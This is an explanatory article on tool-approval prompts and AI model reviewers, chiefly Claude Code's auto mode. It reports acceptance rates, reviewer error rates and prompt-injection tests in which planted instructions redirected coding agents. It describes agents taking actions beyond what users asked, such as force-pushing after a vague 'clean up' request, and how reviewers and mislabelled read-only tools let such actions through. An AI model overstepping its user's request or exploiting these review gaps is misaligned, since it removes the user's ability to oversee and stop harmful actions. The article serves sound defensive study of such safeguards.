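To test saved approvals, a tester can restore the full labels and choose the permanent option for `search_notes`, if the host offers one. The tester then restarts the host and searches again. A new prompt means that the approval didn't last or that another setting overrides it. Next, the tester calls `delete_note`. If the host asked about this tool before but now runs it without a prompt, the approval for searching also covered deletion.

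## How users answer prompts and how model reviewers perform

An approval prompt protects users only if they think before answering, and Claude Code users nearly always answer yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts or the period behind either figure, so the rise could come from new users, different commands or a different way of counting. Both articles promote auto mode, in which a model reviewer takes the user's place.

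### What people do as they gain experience

Many people eventually stop the prompts altogether. New Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, and cover interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

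Anyone who reached 750 sessions between that date and the study's publication averaged about five a day. The curve may therefore partly reflect differences between enthusiasts and other users, rather than changes in each person's habits. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users configuring the product to suit their preferences.

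Experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be right, but most interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't prevent a deletion if `delete_note` has already run.

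Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

Model Context Protocol contributors say that roughly 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, which avoids prompts about writes by removing the ability to write. The figure suggests demand for a firm limit, but it doesn't show how people answer prompts. The other 83% may include people who need to make changes and people who have never heard of the mode.

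### Would fewer prompts protect people better?

The argument for asking less often is that frequent prompts teach users to approve without reading. If a host asks about thirty searches before it asks about one deletion, the user gets used to saying yes and approves the deletion too. A host that runs read-only tools without asking keeps prompts rare enough for people to read them. This concern predates AI agents. Yao and colleagues cite a 2013 study of browser security warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt when they discuss the extra prompts that stricter defaults would cause.

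The argument depends on most prompts being for harmless calls, which is probably true. Anthropic reported that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and some may have been simulations.

If most tool calls are harmless, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that users have stopped reading the prompts. If three calls in every hundred were harmful and users caught every one, they would still accept 97%. Anthropic contrasts the high acceptance rate for tool calls with how users respond to Claude's written plans, 39% of which they reject. The comparison is weak because a plan contains much more to disagree with, and users may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach.

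Showing people a call that they ought to refuse is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, it blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

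This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, though the testers had less to lose than ordinary users. They weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish the task.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the argument that repeated prompts wear people down, although general tiredness would have a similar effect. More importantly, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Keeping everyone as alert as they were early on would have raised the overall catch rate by only a few percentage points.

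Exempting read-only tools may not be enough to keep prompts rare. Claude Code already runs many read-only actions without asking, including file reads and searches, and users still accept 97% of its prompts. If servers label their searches as read-only, the exemption would remove more prompts in a host such as Gemini CLI, which by default asks before every MCP search.

Anthropic's articles also don't test whether people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. An experiment could randomly assign users to a host that prompts for every tool call or one that exempts read-only tools, then show both groups the same dangerous call. Until someone runs this experiment, convenience is a stronger reason than safety for exempting accurately labelled read-only tools.

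Because people missed most dangerous commands from the beginning, making prompts clearer might help as much as showing fewer of them. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol contributors knew of no client that showed hints as context in an approval prompt, though ChatGPT users have described a WRITE badge in the details.

### Four model reviewers

Some hosts now let a model answer permission prompts first. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It later extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Qwen Code also uses its model reviewer by default. In VS Code, users have to turn on model review by choosing Assisted permissions or, in a Codex session, Auto-Review.

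In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. As a result, calls to destructive tools in Claude's connectors might go to the reviewer instead of prompting the user, as they did before.

The table shows how the reviewers differ. "Not stated" means that the information is missing from VS Code's permissions guide, for Assisted permissions and Auto-Review, or from Yao and colleagues, for Qwen Code.

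| Reviewer | What it receives | If it doesn't approve | Role of hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | Blocks the call and tells Claude why; repeated blocks bring back prompts | Not listed among its inputs |
| VS Code, Assisted permissions | Each tool call; anything else not stated | Asks the user | Not stated |
| Codex, Auto-Review | Requests for approval; further context not stated | Not stated | Help decide which MCP calls reach it; not stated whether it reads them |
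| Qwen Code | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly an input |

The effect of a mistaken refusal depends on what the application does next. If Assisted permissions wrongly flags a search, the user answers one question, but if Claude Code's reviewer wrongly refuses one, the agent has to find another way to do the job. Neither arrangement helps when the reviewer wrongly approves a deletion.

### How a call passes through auto mode

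Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules first, with some exceptions. It ignores allow rules that would let any code run, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the riskiest calls skip review. Next, it runs read-only actions and most file edits inside the working folder without review. Nearly everything else, including calls to outside tools, goes to the model reviewer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* doesn't specify whether an MCP tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` counts as a read-only action and so skips review.

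An MCP server's author can require a human answer by giving a tool Anthropic's own `requiresUserInteraction` label. Claude Code then prompts the user directly, even when an allow rule matches.

In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups. Claude Code removes tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. It also removes the agent's own explanations, which might make a bad action look like something the user wanted.

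This protection also limits what the reviewer can check. Suppose a user asks Claude to delete old shopping lists, and Claude calls `delete_note` for note 17. The reviewer can check that the user asked for deletions, but it doesn't receive the search result that would show whether note 17 is a shopping list. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier like this or invented it.

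A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before they reach Claude, and adds a warning if it finds any. Unlike the result review in VS Code's Local sessions, the scan doesn't interrupt the user. Anthropic says the scan covers outside tools in general and doesn't mention `openWorldHint`.

When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In a non-interactive run, where it can't prompt anyone, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on.

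Users can also clear some blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. Telling Claude "you can force-push" (overwrite the history of a shared branch) isn't enough unless the user names the branch. The reviewer also applies restrictions such as "don't push", but a restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message containing it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

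### Published error rates

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode. VS Code's permissions guide warns that the model can make mistakes but gives no error rate for Assisted permissions or Auto-Review. Yao and colleagues didn't measure how often Qwen Code's reviewer errs.

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
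| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | Missed 7% |

The top three rows come from the March article and the others from August, so they don't all describe the same version. The small set of real actions is the most relevant to ordinary use, because in those cases the agent was trying to help and went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent, for example by wrongly taking "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

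The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer further by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions, and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the user's environment, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

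The March rates are easier to interpret with an example of 1,000 calls reaching the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of calls that are dangerous, so the example assumes 10 are. The reviewer first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check that reasons about the calls the filter flagged.

| Step | 990 harmless calls | 10 dangerous calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter flags | 990 × 8.5% ≈ 84 | 10 × 93.4% ≈ 9.3 |
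| Slower check still blocks | 990 × 0.4% ≈ 4 | 10 × 83% ≈ 8.3 |
| Calls that run in the end | About 986 | About 1.7 |

The slower check prevents about 80 needless blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous call. About 12 calls end up blocked, a third of them by mistake.

The reviewer's results depend heavily on the assumed share of dangerous calls. If only one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer would block about five of every 1,000 calls, and four of those would be harmless. It would miss one dangerous call for roughly every 6,000 calls it reviews.

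The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so between one and three of the ten dangerous calls might get through.

People who performed like the paid testers would stop one or two of the ten. Someone who read every prompt carefully might stop nearly all of them, and Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for such a user. That is consistent with the August article's claim that auto mode is safer than a typical user.

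Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in general.

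### Attacks through planted instructions

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic paid, tested Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, an attacker had planted instructions in content that the agent would come across. In some tasks the agent's tools returned text, and in others the agent operated a browser through screenshots. Both products used the same MCP tools to control the browser.

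Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with Auto-Review on and 137 of 720 (19.03%) with Full Access, which skips the reviewer. Auto-Review seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The result may also depend on Codex's approval rule, because the reviewer handles only calls that would otherwise prompt the user. The browser tools' hints could have affected which calls reached the reviewer, but Anthropic doesn't describe the hints.

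None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permissions bypassed and no reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well the reviewer works, though it is good evidence that these models resisted this set of attacks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-Review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

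### Judging a call and describing a tool

A tool's risk hint is the same for every call, whereas a model reviewer can take into account what the user asked for and what the call contains. If a user asks Claude to delete one note and the agent tries to delete forty, `destructiveHint: true` is equally accurate for each call, but a reviewer can detect that the agent has gone beyond the request.

A rule based on hints is easier to predict and check than a model reviewer, which also takes time and computing power on each call. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when the reviewer has too little information about the user's environment.

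Using a model reviewer still requires trusting the server, because the reviewer, like a rule based on hints, can't examine a remote tool's code. If `search_notes` secretly deletes notes, the reviewer will probably approve the call as an ordinary search.

A host that uses hints to choose which calls to review can miss more dangerous calls than the reviewer's error rate suggests. Suppose the host runs tools marked read-only without review, and two of the ten dangerous calls in the earlier example go to tools falsely marked that way. The reviewer then checks only the other eight and, at a miss rate of 17%, lets through about 1.4. Adding the two unreviewed calls, about 3.4 dangerous calls run instead of 1.7. The host could avoid the extra misses by using hints only to add scrutiny, but it would then have to review every search.
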